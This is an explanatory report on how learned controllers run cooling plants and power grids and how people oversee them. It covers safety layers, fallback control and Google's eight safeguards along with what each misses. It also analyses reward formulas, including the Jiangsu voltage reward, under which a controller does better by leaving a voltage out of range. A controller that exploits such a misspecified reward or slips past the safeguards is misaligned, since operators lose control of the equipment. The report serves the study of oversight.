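# Oversight of learned controllers in communication networks, power grids and data centres

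## How a learned controller runs infrastructure and who can stop it

Power grids, mobile networks and data-centre cooling systems need constant adjustment. Their voltages, transmission power and valve settings have to change as demand and the weather change and machines wear out. For decades, automatic devices with fixed rules have made the routine adjustments, and people in control rooms have made the rest. Over roughly the past ten years, companies and researchers have added learned controllers, which are control programs whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error rather than from rules written by an engineer.

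A learned controller works in a closed loop: it repeatedly measures, decides and acts, and each action changes what it measures next. It usually picks a setpoint, a target value such as a water temperature or a voltage, and leaves a simpler local controller to hold that value, for example by moving a valve. The operator, the person in the control room responsible for the system, may see each choice before it takes effect, or may see them only if something goes wrong.

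### One cycle in a cooling plant

This example uses an invented plant that cools a hospital. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, cools water. Pumps send the water round the building, where it absorbs heat, and a cooling tower on the roof releases that heat. The figures are made up, but the design follows a real one that Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, ran it in two commercial facilities.

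At 14:00 the building management system, the computer that runs the plant, collects sensor readings of water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. Some of these readings form the state, the list of numbers the controller works from. Luo and colleagues kept 50 of the 176 measurements they had.

The chilled-water setpoint stands at 7.0 °C and the plant draws 410 kilowatts. Warmer water would save electricity, because the chiller would have less work to do, but the hospital's engineers do not allow the water above 8.5 °C. For each setpoint it might choose, the controller predicts the power draw and the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes. It makes each prediction with several neural networks, which began their training from different random values. Where data are thin their answers scatter, and the scatter serves as a measure of uncertainty. A setpoint survives only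 if

predicted temperature + scatter ≤ 8.5 °C.

For a setpoint of 8.0 °C, the networks predict 8.2 with a scatter of 0.2. Adding the two gives 8.4, which is within the limit, so the setpoint passes. For 8.3 °C they predict 8.4 with a scatter of 0.3. The total of 8.7 exceeds the limit, so the controller rejects this setpoint even though the prediction alone was within the limit. Of the setpoints that pass, the controller chooses the one with the lowest predicted power, again with an allowance for scatter. Here that is 8.0 °C, at 380 kilowatts. The real system compared up to 100,000 combinations of twelve settings this way at every step. In about one step in twenty, it deliberately chose a promising but less certain action to produce data for its next round of training.

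The building management system then checks the proposal against its own rules. One rule forbids a change of more than half a degree at once, so the system passes on 7.5 °C instead of 8.0 °C. A separate check like this, which blocks or replaces actions that would break a limit, is called a safety layer or, in some papers, a shield. The chiller's local controller then adjusts the compressor until the water leaves at 7.5 °C. At 14:05 the sensors report again. Power has fallen to 395 kilowatts, and an afternoon clinic has begun to warm the building. The learned controller's next decision starts from these conditions, which its last decision partly caused.

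### What the controller maximises and what holds it back

The reward is the number that training drives up. In the hospital it is the electricity used in each five-minute step, with a minus sign in front: 410 kilowatts gives a reward of −34.2 kilowatt-hours and 380 kilowatts gives −31.7. Nothing in that number concerns patients. Their comfort enters through constraints, limits that the controller may not cross whatever the reward. In slightly simplified form, the controller has to

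maximise the expected sum of γᵗ rₜ, subject to x ≤ aₜ ≤ y and c(sₜ, sₜ₊₁, …) ≤ u,

where rₜ is the reward at step t, aₜ the action and sₜ the state, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The limits x and y apply to the action itself, and software can guarantee them by never sending anything outside the range. The limit u applies to something the plant does afterwards, such as the water temperature, and it holds only if the prediction was right.

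These limits were hard to write down. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. The facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a rule, but they had never had to list all their rules in advance. Some combinations of rules left the controller with no permitted action.

Designers can instead add a penalty to the reward for breaking a limit. Suppose the hospital's controller earns 1 point for every kilowatt-hour it saves and loses 2 points for every degree above 8.5 °C. If running one degree over saves 3 kilowatt-hours, the controller gains a point by breaking the limit. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that a controller may ignore the limit if the penalty is too small and becomes overly cautious if it is too large. Safety layers avoid this trade-off,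 but someone must know the system well enough to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Su and colleagues warn that even a theoretical guarantee may fail on a real grid, because the model behind it is never exact.

When the checks rule out every action, or the water exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance, a fallback controller takes over. This simpler controller, usually rule-based, runs the plant whenever the learned controller is off. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. If someone disabled the learned controller by hand, a person had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

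### Training in a simulator or from records

Engineers train most of these controllers by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. To keep the errors out of working infrastructure, they train it in a simulator or on records of how the system ran before.

A learned controller can make mistakes in a simulator without harm, but the simulator never matches the real plant exactly. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Its developers had tuned the simulator until its energy totals were within about 6 per cent of real measurements. Over 90 simulated days, energy cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour under the learned controller and 8.8 cents under the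 factory's rules. On the real network, the learned controller did slightly worse than the rules, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its shortfall below the target temperature was 3.5 degrees against 1.1. The live trial lasted only three days and the two runs began from different conditions, so the exact figures mean little, but the learned controller did not show the advantage it had in simulation.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites a learned controller that ran in a real building for a two-month cooling season. It controlled indoor temperatures far more closely than the best rule-based alternative and used no more energy. Such trials are uncommon, and the review cites an earlier count in which only 11 per cent of studies of reinforcement learning in buildings included a test in a real building.

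Records have a different weakness, which is that they can lack evidence about settings that were rarely or never tried. Luo and colleagues had no good simulator and began with less than a year of data from the rule-based control. Those rules had kept many settings constant, so the data hardly showed what changing them would have done. The neural networks learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant alone, yet their average error was low. The team found the fault by changing one input setting at a time and comparing the shift in the prediction with what cooling engineers expected. They fixed it by choosing the inputs more carefully and by training only on data from days when the learned controller was in charge. In live tests lasting three months at each site, the learned controller and the rules ran on alternate days. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy than the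 rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

The controller has met only some of the conditions it will face. The difference between the conditions of training and those of use is called distribution shift. At the hospital, a heatwave beyond anything in the records would cause it, and so would routine maintenance. Mineral deposits slowly foul a heat exchanger, and when a technician cleans it, the chiller suddenly becomes more efficient and the old predictions are wrong. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day to keep up, which also means that the program running on Friday was not quite the one an operator judged trustworthy on Monday. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) proposes another remedy for local power grids, a controller that hands over to a conventional optimiser whenever its own uncertainty passes a threshold.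 The designers set that threshold from a sample of known critical situations, so the protection is least certain in situations missing from the sample.

### Rules, trained controllers and language-model agents

Hand-written automation is still the norm. Its rules can be crude, but an engineer can read the line of code that closed a valve, and the same readings always produce the same action. It can still fail badly when individually sensible rules interact.

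An RL controller replaces the readable line with thousands of fitted numbers, but it can still do only a few things. The cooling controller outputs twelve settings, each within a range, and training cannot make it do anything else. Many real systems combine learned control with hand-written rules. Luo and colleagues used a hand-written rule to set the number of running chillers, because switching a chiller has effects that last for hours and their networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

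An agent built on a language model reads instructions and data as text, issues commands, reads the results and carries on. It can do anything its access rights allow, which may include deleting the system it was meant to repair. An engineer can write a limit on water temperature as an inequality, but no such formula covers every harmful command. The American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, say in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025) that language models usually contain deliberate randomness, so the same request can produce different answers, and that they can produce plausible falsehoods. The agencies advise almost without reservation against using language models for safety decisions. They find language models mostly in business software, and predictive models closer to the machines.

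### Where the person stands

The same controller can run under very different kinds of oversight. If the hospital's engineer must approve each action, the proposal of 8.0 °C appears on her screen and the plant stays as it is until she accepts. This is formally the strictest arrangement, but it is an effective check only to the extent that she has grounds for refusing, and she has little basis for a decision when she sees twelve figures and a predicted saving without reasons.

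Under supervision, the controller changes the setpoints itself while an operator watches and can switch it off. The live cooling tests worked this way, and both the developers and the building-system provider could end a session if a recommendation made them uneasy.

She may also be at home, and hear from the plant only when an alarm goes off. Water at 9 °C will set it off, but she won't hear about a controller that wastes money while staying within every limit. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Some plants can respond without calling an operator. In the Darmstadt factory, the rules take over when a storage temperature leaves its permitted range, and the learned controller resumes automatically once the temperature is back in range.

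Reviewing a controller's decisions afterwards cannot prevent the first mistake, but it can find faults that no alarm covers. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their controller's choices with what the rules would have produced, and found that some constraints were needlessly tight. Review needs good records, and the two agencies ask for logs of inputs and outputs that identify the AI system separately from people and ordinary machines. A careful company can also begin with review alone. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test bed for data-centre cooling, recommends a "shadow mode" in which the controller computes actions from live data and the plant logs them without carrying them out.

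### How much time there is

Which of these positions is available depends largely on how fast the control loop runs. Grid engineers have long divided their work by speed. Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*, describe how layers of control, each slower and wider in reach than the last, take over in turn after a power station fails. The slow end includes dispatch, which resets the output of running power stations, and unit commitment, which decides which large ones to start or stop (*Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, 2012).

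| Control loop | Time scale | Source of the time scale | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency control of grid stability | Tens of milliseconds | Su and colleagues | Set rules beforehand, review afterwards |
| Primary frequency control | Seconds | Dall'Anese and colleagues | Set rules beforehand, review afterwards |
| Automatic generation control | Tens of seconds to minutes | Dall'Anese and colleagues | Supervise |
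| Factory heating | New action every 3 minutes | Lademann and colleagues | Supervise or answer alarms |
| Building cooling | New action every 5 minutes | Luo and colleagues | Approve for a while, then supervise |
| Dispatch | 15 minutes to an hour | *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* | Approve |
| Unit commitment | Hours or days | *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* | Approve after discussion |

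A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a light, so nobody can approve an action that is due within tens of milliseconds. In control loops this fast, people approve the rule the controller follows rather than each action. When a controller plans a day ahead, people have time to question its proposal and ask for another.

A learned controller that adjusts data-centre cooling every five minutes leaves enough time for an engineer to approve each setpoint, but at two minutes per check, the 288 daily checks would take more than nine and a half hours. Gamble and Gao report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that Google's data-centre staff found it too much work to carry out the system's recommendations, so the company let the system control cooling directly under supervision.

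A supervisor has to notice a fault before it does damage, so the length of the cycle is not the only thing that matters. A hospital warms slowly, and someone who checks the screen every ten minutes will probably catch a bad setpoint in time. On a grid there can be far less time, and CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that where AI acts directly on equipment, problems can grow before operators notice them.

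Three problems can defeat any of these arrangements. First, the goal may be wrong, so a controller earns its full reward, or fulfils an intent (a statement of the result an operator wants from a network), while doing something the operator never wanted. If the fault is in the reward, this is called reward misspecification. Second, a cascade may begin, in which each failure overloads or disables the next part of the system. Third, the operator may no longer be able to take over, because years of automation have caused deskilling, the loss of the ability to do the work by hand.

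## Data-centre cooling at Google and Meta

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and in many data centres cooling uses more energy than anything except the servers. Cooling suits a learned controller fairly well because temperatures change over minutes, sensors are plentiful and electricity use is easy to measure. Google has used a learned controller to set its cooling since at least 2018, and Meta since 2021. Both companies report savings from live operation but have published far more about the savings than about what went wrong.

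### Google's first system gave advice

Google began applying machine learning to its data centres in 2014. By 2016 it had a system that recommended settings, which staff vetted and carried out (Evans and Gao, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, 2016). One set of neural networks, trained on past readings from thousands of sensors, predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two further sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check each recommendation against the site's operating limits.

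The team tested the system in a working data centre. Their graph of a typical day shows the PUE dropping when staff switched the recommendations on and jumping back up when they switched them off. Cooling energy fell by 40 per cent, but total electricity use fell by much less. Evans and Gao put the overall saving at 15 per cent of the PUE overhead, the part of the PUE above 1.0. In a hypothetical data centre with a PUE of 1.12, that saving would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and cut total electricity use by 1.6 per cent.

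Switching a system on and off at one site is a reasonable test, but Evans and Gao do not report how many days the test ran or what the weather was. They promised a publication explaining the method. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40 per cent claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

The operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines rather than fewer. Gamble and Gao report that they also wanted similar savings without having to carry out the recommendations by hand. VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) quotes one operator, Dan Fuenffinger, as saying that automation allowed finer adjustments, more often and with fewer mistakes. By its own account, Google removed the approval step because the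 operators found it a burden, although nobody had shown that the step was unnecessary.

### The 2018 system and its eight safeguards

The 2018 system ran in Google's cloud. Every five minutes it collected a snapshot from the sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The system filtered and ranked these combinations much as the hospital's controller did, then sent its choice to the data centre. The local control system there checked the choice against a separate set of limits before applying it.

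Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but do not discuss what they would miss, so the right-hand column is inferred from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of low-confidence actions | The controller tries something its training data barely cover | A prediction that is confident and wrong |
| Checks against limits in the cloud and again on site | A software fault or garbled message produces an unsafe command | A harmful action that both sets of limits allow |
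| Constant communication between cloud and plant | The connection drops and the plant keeps following old instructions | Wrong data that arrive on time |
| Continuous monitoring of the safety limits | An approved action pushes the plant over a limit after all | Waste or damage within the limits, or a faulty sensor |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | A misbehaving controller stays in charge | The violation that triggers the switch |
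| Smooth transfer during the switch | A sudden change of settings disturbs the plant | A fault that needs an abrupt response |
| Rule-based control as a backup | The plant has no controller once AI control ends | Conditions that the rules also handle badly |
| Human override | The automatic checks miss something a person can see | Anything that nobody notices in time |

Gamble and Gao do not explain how the system calculates its confidence. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to Google's. Theirs compared the predictions of ten neural networks trained on the same records. If a thermometer had read two degrees low for a year, all ten could agree closely on the wrong temperature.

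Google's operators wrote the limits checked in the cloud, and the local system had a separate list. Having two lists protects well against a bug in the cloud software, but not against a danger that nobody thought to include. Google also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than it might have, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A good record in the narrow range would be weak evidence of safety in the wider one, because the controller would be choosing actions that had not been available to it before.

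Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules then took over. This is a strong safeguard in cooling because those rules can run the plant for as long as necessary. The automatic switch out of AI control is weaker than it seems because it responds only after a violation has happened, so it can only limit how long the violation lasts.

### What the 30 per cent was measured against

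The system improved cooling efficiency by 12 per cent at launch and by about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured this in kilowatts per ton, the electrical power the plant needs for each ton of cooling. A ton of cooling is a rate of heat removal, roughly 3.5 kilowatts. A plant that used 0.60 kilowatts per ton would use 0.42 after a 30 per cent improvement.

The baseline was performance before AI control, not the performance of a conventional controller running during the same weeks. Dividing energy use by tons of cooling corrects for the amount of heat the servers produced but not for the weather, and a cooling plant can remove the same heat with less electricity on a cold day.

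Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to data, because the number of training examples grew from about 12 million to over 80 million in the same period. That number rose almost linearly, so their graph cannot separate the effect of more data from that of anything else that changed between September 2017 and July 2018. The graph also plots a trailing twelve-month figure, although the system had been in place for only months. If the average included months before the launch, part of the apparent improvement came from those months dropping out. Luo and colleagues' controller also improved during its trial, but they were more cautious about the cause, suggesting more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for savings.

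Google did not publish the limits or the number of violations, automatic switches or human overrides. The number of sites is also unclear, because Gamble and Gao write of multiple data centres and VentureBeat of one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could have been predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. For oversight, the missing counts matter more than the name of the method, because without them an outsider cannot tell how often the safeguards were used, if at all.

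### A live trial with a proper comparison

In a trial in two commercial buildings, Luo and colleagues ran the learned controller and the buildings' rules on alternate days, which gave a comparison that Google's 2018 figures lack. The saving was 9 per cent at a chiller plant serving several university buildings and 13 per cent at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The team left out the first two hours after each handover, so that conditions left by one controller would not affect the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and demand for cooling. Their partner Trane had tuned the rules before the trial, so the savings over an average plant would probably have been larger. The learned controller kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

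Savings were largest in cool weather with low demand. The controller was least useful on hot days with high demand, when a cooling failure would matter most, because the machines were running close to full capacity and there was little it could adjust.

The controller learned to run the cooling towers harder, which used more electricity there but saved more at the chillers by supplying them with colder water. It also learned to compensate for a sensor inside a chiller that read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the limit was 45 °F (about 7 °C). It set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F in the main pipe. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F, over the limit, until the controller adapted. Luo and colleagues do not report that this happened, though they did see readings jump when someone recalibrated the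 chillers' sensors.

Much of their paper describes such practical problems. The site produced only about 300 data points a day, and the facility manager expected the controller to match the rules within a few weeks. One limit was a formula that combined six measurements and manager-set values. During the trial, engineers several times changed the software that passed the controller's decisions to the equipment, so the same decision could have different effects from week to week. The controller had a minute to search its options before its readings went out of date. It also had to handle two ways of running the plant, since in cold weather the water can cool without the chillers' compressors. The order in which chillers switched on could change only every few weeks, and the team left that decision out.

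The sensor data were often faulty. Some sensors were stuck on one value, some gave physically implausible readings, and some used different units from the limits set for them. Automatic checks caught many of these faults. The team found others only by watching the controller closely, or after the plant had already switched back to rule-based control. The trial was too short to compare versions of the controller, so Luo and colleagues cannot tell which of their many fixes mattered.

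Google's data centres were probably an easier place to start than commercial buildings. Luo and colleagues point out that demand for cooling is relatively stable in the data centres, while in the buildings it changes with the number of people inside. Their controller for commercial buildings also had to coordinate more chillers and stay within more limits.

### Meta trained its controller in a simulator

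Meta took a different approach, which it described in 2024. Most of its data centres cool their servers with outside air, and spray mist into that air when it is too hot or too dry. The air must stay between 18 and 30 °C and between 13 and 80 per cent relative humidity. The learned controller sets one value, the volume of air that the fans supply. Supplying less air saves fan electricity and, on hot or dry days, water, but if the volume is too low, the servers warm up and their hot exhaust leaks back to the intake side.

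Meta trained the controller in a physics-based simulation of the building. Starting from a real past reading, the training program tried various airflows in the simulator, which predicted the next temperatures and the reward for each. The program kept the combinations of situation and action that earned the highest rewards and trained the controller to reproduce them. With the simulator, the engineers could also include weather that had never occurred at the site and prepare a controller for a new data centre that had no records yet.

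In 2021 Meta gave the controller direct control of airflow in one data-centre region. Over the next couple of years, the region used on average 20 per cent less fan energy and 4 per cent less water, and Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. By 2024 the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

Meta's results come from live use of a controller trained in simulation. They are more encouraging than those from the Darmstadt factory, where a simulator-trained controller lost its advantage on the real network. But Meta's 20 per cent saving covers only the supply fans, so it is not comparable with Google's 30 per cent. Meta compares its controller with the airflow that the building's old control logic would have set, and reports no trial in which the two ran on alternating days. It also does not list safeguards as Google does, or explain how staff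 would take over.

### A controller cannot learn from penalties it has never received

Meta chose simulation because a controller that learned on the live site might overheat it. The risk depends on how the controller learns its temperature limits. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) examines the common method of penalising the controller only after the temperature has left the permitted range. The controller cannot tell a warm room from a dangerously hot one until it has been penalised, so it has to overheat the servers, usually many times, to learn the limit.

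The team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore measured this in a simulated data centre. The controller chose new settings every 15 minutes, with a target temperature of around 21 °C and a safety limit of 32 °C. Once trained, it used 20 to 25 per cent less power than a conventional controller. During the 50 days of learning, however, it broke the limit more than 1,000 times in the worst case, or in over a fifth of its 4,800 decisions. The temperature sometimes exceeded the limit by more than 15 °C. Choosing a cooler target did not solve the problem.

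Their remedy is to train the new controller on old records to imitate the existing one before it runs the plant. Its behaviour is then already safe when it starts. With this training, it reached a good level of performance in about 50 days of further learning, compared with about 400 days without it.

After that, a safety layer predicts the result of every action. In its simplest form it uses the equation

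T = T_in + cP/f,

where T is the temperature of the hall, T_in that of the supplied air, P the heat from the servers, f the airflow and c a constant fitted to past data. If the predicted temperature is too high, the layer looks for the smallest change that makes the action safe. It

minimises ‖a′ − a‖² subject to T(a′) ≤ 32 °C,

where a is the proposed action and a′ the corrected one. Suppose, with invented numbers and c equal to 1, that the controller proposes air at 20 °C and 8 kilograms a second while the servers give off 100 kilowatts. The prediction is 20 + 100/8 = 32.5 °C, which is too hot. Air at roughly 19.8 °C and 8.2 kilograms a second brings it to 32.0 °C, and the controller's plan stays almost intact.

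Wang and colleagues could fit this equation using only records of safe operation, because the laws of heat transfer are the same above and below the temperature limit. They also tried a neural network as the predictor, but when they trained it on safe records alone, it predicted overheating poorly because those records contained no examples of it. A refined version of the equation, which follows the temperature through each 15-minute period, was wrong by less than 0.9 °C on average.

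The team then simulated the data centre with a record of server activity from a real one:

| Controller | Average power | Violations while learning | Median excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 kW | not given | not given |
| Learned, with penalties | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.5 °C |
| Learned, with corrections | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.7 °C |
| Learned, with corrections that assume the fastest recorded rise in server load | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.3 °C |

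The most cautious version removed more than 99 per cent of the violations and gave up less than a tenth of the power saving, which is a very good trade if the simulation is right.

Wang and colleagues also tested a controller that switches to safe settings as soon as the temperature exceeds the limit, much like the automatic switch on Google's list. In a simpler 50-day simulation, it still produced hundreds of violations, because it switched only after a violation had occurred. The correcting layer produced five. Google's system also checked actions beforehand, so the result doesn't show how well that system worked, but it does suggest that checking actions beforehand matters more than switching to safe settings afterwards.

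Even the corrected controller occasionally broke the limit. Wang and colleagues consider it difficult to guarantee compliance because server load changes unpredictably, and they suggest keeping a spare cooling unit ready as a last defence. The basic equation also assumes the hall's air is perfectly mixed. For halls with hot spots, they built a more detailed model, and using it saved about 14 per cent of total power in another simulation.

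Luo and colleagues avoided penalties because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values for breaking each limit. They relied instead on neural networks trained mostly on data from normal operation. These networks had the weakness that Wang and colleagues found, and the allowance for scatter was meant to compensate for it.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Learned cooling control is now a commercial product. Uptime Institute (2025), a company that advises and certifies data centres, names Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics as examples of software that adjusts cooling equipment automatically. It gives this kind of control a trust rating of 35 per cent. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37 per cent of the equipment and service companies surveyed offered AI features and another 25 per cent were developing them. Cooling was among the most common uses, at 40 per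 cent. An AI feature for cooling may only analyse or advise, so these figures do not show how many plants learned controllers run.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on existing records and ran it for 2,000 hours in a production data centre. It saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy, and they report no violation of any safety or operating limit.

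*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Nanyang and the Chinese company Alibaba that brings back, as an option, the human approval that Google dropped. The system tries each proposed action in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with live sensor data, and corrects the action if it breaks a limit. An engineer can then use the simulated result to help decide whether to approve the action, change it or choose a more cautious one. Zhang and colleagues report savings of up to 4.09 per cent in case studies on a real data centre's cooling system. Wang and colleagues found much larger savings in simulations, though the plants and baselines differ.

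Zhang and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of operators who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024. In its survey of data centres, Uptime Institute (2026) found that operators trusted AI most for analysing sensor data and predicting maintenance needs, and less for autonomous control.

### No reported failures, and why that proves little

A search of public sources up to December 2026 found no report of a learned cooling controller causing an outage, overheating servers or damaging equipment. This is weak evidence of safety, but it is mildly reassuring because Google and Meta have run such controllers for years and a major outage at either would have been hard to hide.

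Few published controllers have been tested in a real plant. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts. Eighteen had tested their method only in simulation, and five had tested it on physical equipment or in a working facility.

The live tests are also short compared with the life of a data centre. When a test records no violations, a standard rule of thumb gives the upper limit on the violation rate, at 95 per cent confidence, as 3 divided by the length of the test. Zhan and colleagues report 2,000 hours without a violation, so the upper limit is 0.0015 violations per hour, or about one every four weeks.

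When the safety rules take over from a misbehaving controller, the servers stay cool and the failure is recorded only in the plant's log, which the public doesn't see. Most published accounts come from the companies and researchers who built the controllers, and they have more reason to announce savings than to publish those logs. Luo and colleagues are an exception. They describe a model that ignored its own actions, limits that left the controller with nothing it was allowed to do, and bad sensor data that got the controller removed from control. None of these problems caused an outage, and outsiders know about them because the team chose to write a paper about the difficulties.

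## Voltage control in Jiangsu and New England: what the reward leaves out

A wrong voltage affects every customer on that part of the grid, whereas a cooling fault affects one building. Researchers in China and the United States have trained learned controllers to correct grid voltages and, unlike Google, have published their reward formulas. Readers can therefore calculate the reward for each action and look for drawbacks that the formula ignores. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation, including the results of a prototype that ran in a working control centre.

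### How a grid holds its voltage

Engineers usually give a voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. On a 220-kilovolt line, 1.00 means 220 kilovolts, and the usual band of 0.95 to 1.05 is 209 to 231 kilovolts. Manufacturers design equipment for roughly this range. When the voltage is too low, many motors draw more current to do the same work, which heats them and pulls the voltage down further. When it is too high, insulation can fail. Protective devices can also disconnect power stations, as happened in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

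Generators correct the voltage with reactive power, which flows back and forth between the generator and the magnetic fields of motors and transformers without doing lasting work. Supplying more reactive power at one point raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), generators typically follow a voltage schedule that the grid company sets in advance. Other devices may respond to local readings, a central program or a person's command.

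A tap-changing transformer adjusts voltage by changing the ratio between the turns of wire in its two coils. At a ratio of 2 to 1, it converts 220 kilovolts to 110. If the input sags to 209, the output falls to 104.5, and moving the tap until the ratio is 1.9 to 1 brings it back to 110. The tap changer is a mechanical switch that wears a little with every move, so operators prefer to use it sparingly.

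These devices cope well with local disturbances, but operators still have to step in daily. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that operators work from tables, which engineers prepare by simulating the worst conditions they expect. On a day that differs from the simulations, the tables may be too cautious or not cautious enough. The team proposed Grid Mind, a learned controller that reads the state of the network and suggests new settings for several generators together.

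### The prototype in Jiangsu

A version of Grid Mind went into the control centre of the State Grid Corporation of China's Jiangsu company in November 2019. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports a demonstration on the high-voltage network of one city, Zhangjiagang. The network has 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power plants with 12 generators. The prototype exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the software that operators use to monitor and run the grid. It took less than 20 milliseconds to calculate a voltage setpoint for each plant from the latest snapshot of voltages and power flows.

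The controller had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 and avoid overloading any line. Within those limits, its goal was to cut transmission losses, the electricity the lines waste as heat, by at least 0.5 per cent. Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020 the team collected 7,249 snapshots, and the controller found valid settings for 99.41 per cent of them. Losses fell by an average of 3.64 per cent. In 1,019 snapshots at least one voltage was outside the allowed range, and the controller fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five.

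These figures are less impressive than they look. A snapshot every five minutes would have given about 12,100 over the period, and the paper does not explain why 40 per cent are missing. The controller also trained on data from the same six weeks. The team made two further copies of the data, shuffled everything and kept 20 per cent for testing. If they split the data after copying it, as their description suggests, nearly every test snapshot also had a copy in the training set.

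A companion paper, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), suggests that the task was fairly easy. It used 10,433 Jiangsu snapshots that needed correction, with 1,000 set aside for testing. Choosing plant setpoints at random, with up to 1,000 attempts per case, solved all but 13 test cases and took about 12 attempts on average. The RL controller in its most predictable form solved all but 22, each at the first attempt, so its advantage was speed. In a few cases, no plant setpoints seemed to work, so an operator would have needed other equipment, such as capacitors.

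### Did the prototype control the grid?

The Jiangsu paper's conclusion attributes its results to "massive numerical simulations", in which a power-flow program calculated the voltages and currents that a setting would produce. The published results do not show that the generators ever received the prototype's setpoints, although one sentence in the paper reads as if the controller adjusted them every five minutes. Diao and colleagues mention closed-loop control only as a separate pilot, then under way, which was to switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone.

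The original design also put a person between the controller and the grid. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), a set of slides from June 2019, shows the controller suggesting an action with its expected effect, and a supervisor verifying it before anyone carries it out. Shi and Wang expected the system to assist operators in the medium term and eventually to become the core of a grid-operating "robot". The Jiangsu prototype most likely ran alongside the live system and proposed actions, but there is no evidence of how often operators followed its proposals.

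No public report of the closed-loop pilot's outcome has been found, though a later paper co-written by Di Shi, a co-author of the Jiangsu work, cites a 2021 article with "field demonstration application" in its title. Viebahn (2022) judged that reinforcement learning for decision support in power systems had remained a research niche without substantial deployment. Shi says on his website that 15 utility companies now use software from the firm he founded. That software may include programs derived from Grid Mind, but his statement does not establish that a learned controller sets voltages at any of the companies.

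### What the Jiangsu reward counted

The published reward depends on whether any limit is broken and on what happens to losses:

| Result of the action | Reward |
|---|---|
| A voltage or line limit is broken | −(overload term)/10 − (voltage term)/100 |
| All limits hold and losses fall | 50, plus 10 for each percentage point saved |
| All limits hold and losses stay level or rise by less than 2 per cent | between −1 and −2 |
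| All limits hold and losses rise by 2 per cent or more | −100 |

For each voltage outside the band, the voltage term is (V − 1.07) × (V − 0.97). At a voltage of 1.08 this gives 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011, so the penalty is about 0.00001. If the only available correction raises losses by 1 per cent, the controller receives a reward of −1.5 for making it, and so does better by leaving the voltage too high. Measuring in kilovolts would raise the penalty to about 0.5, which is still less than 1.5.

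The printed formula may contain an error, since the companion paper multiplies a similar voltage term by 1,000 instead of dividing it by 100. The problem would also have been rare in Jiangsu, because the controller could nearly always correct the voltage and cut losses together. But testing the controller when the two goals agree doesn't show which one carries more weight in the reward when they conflict.

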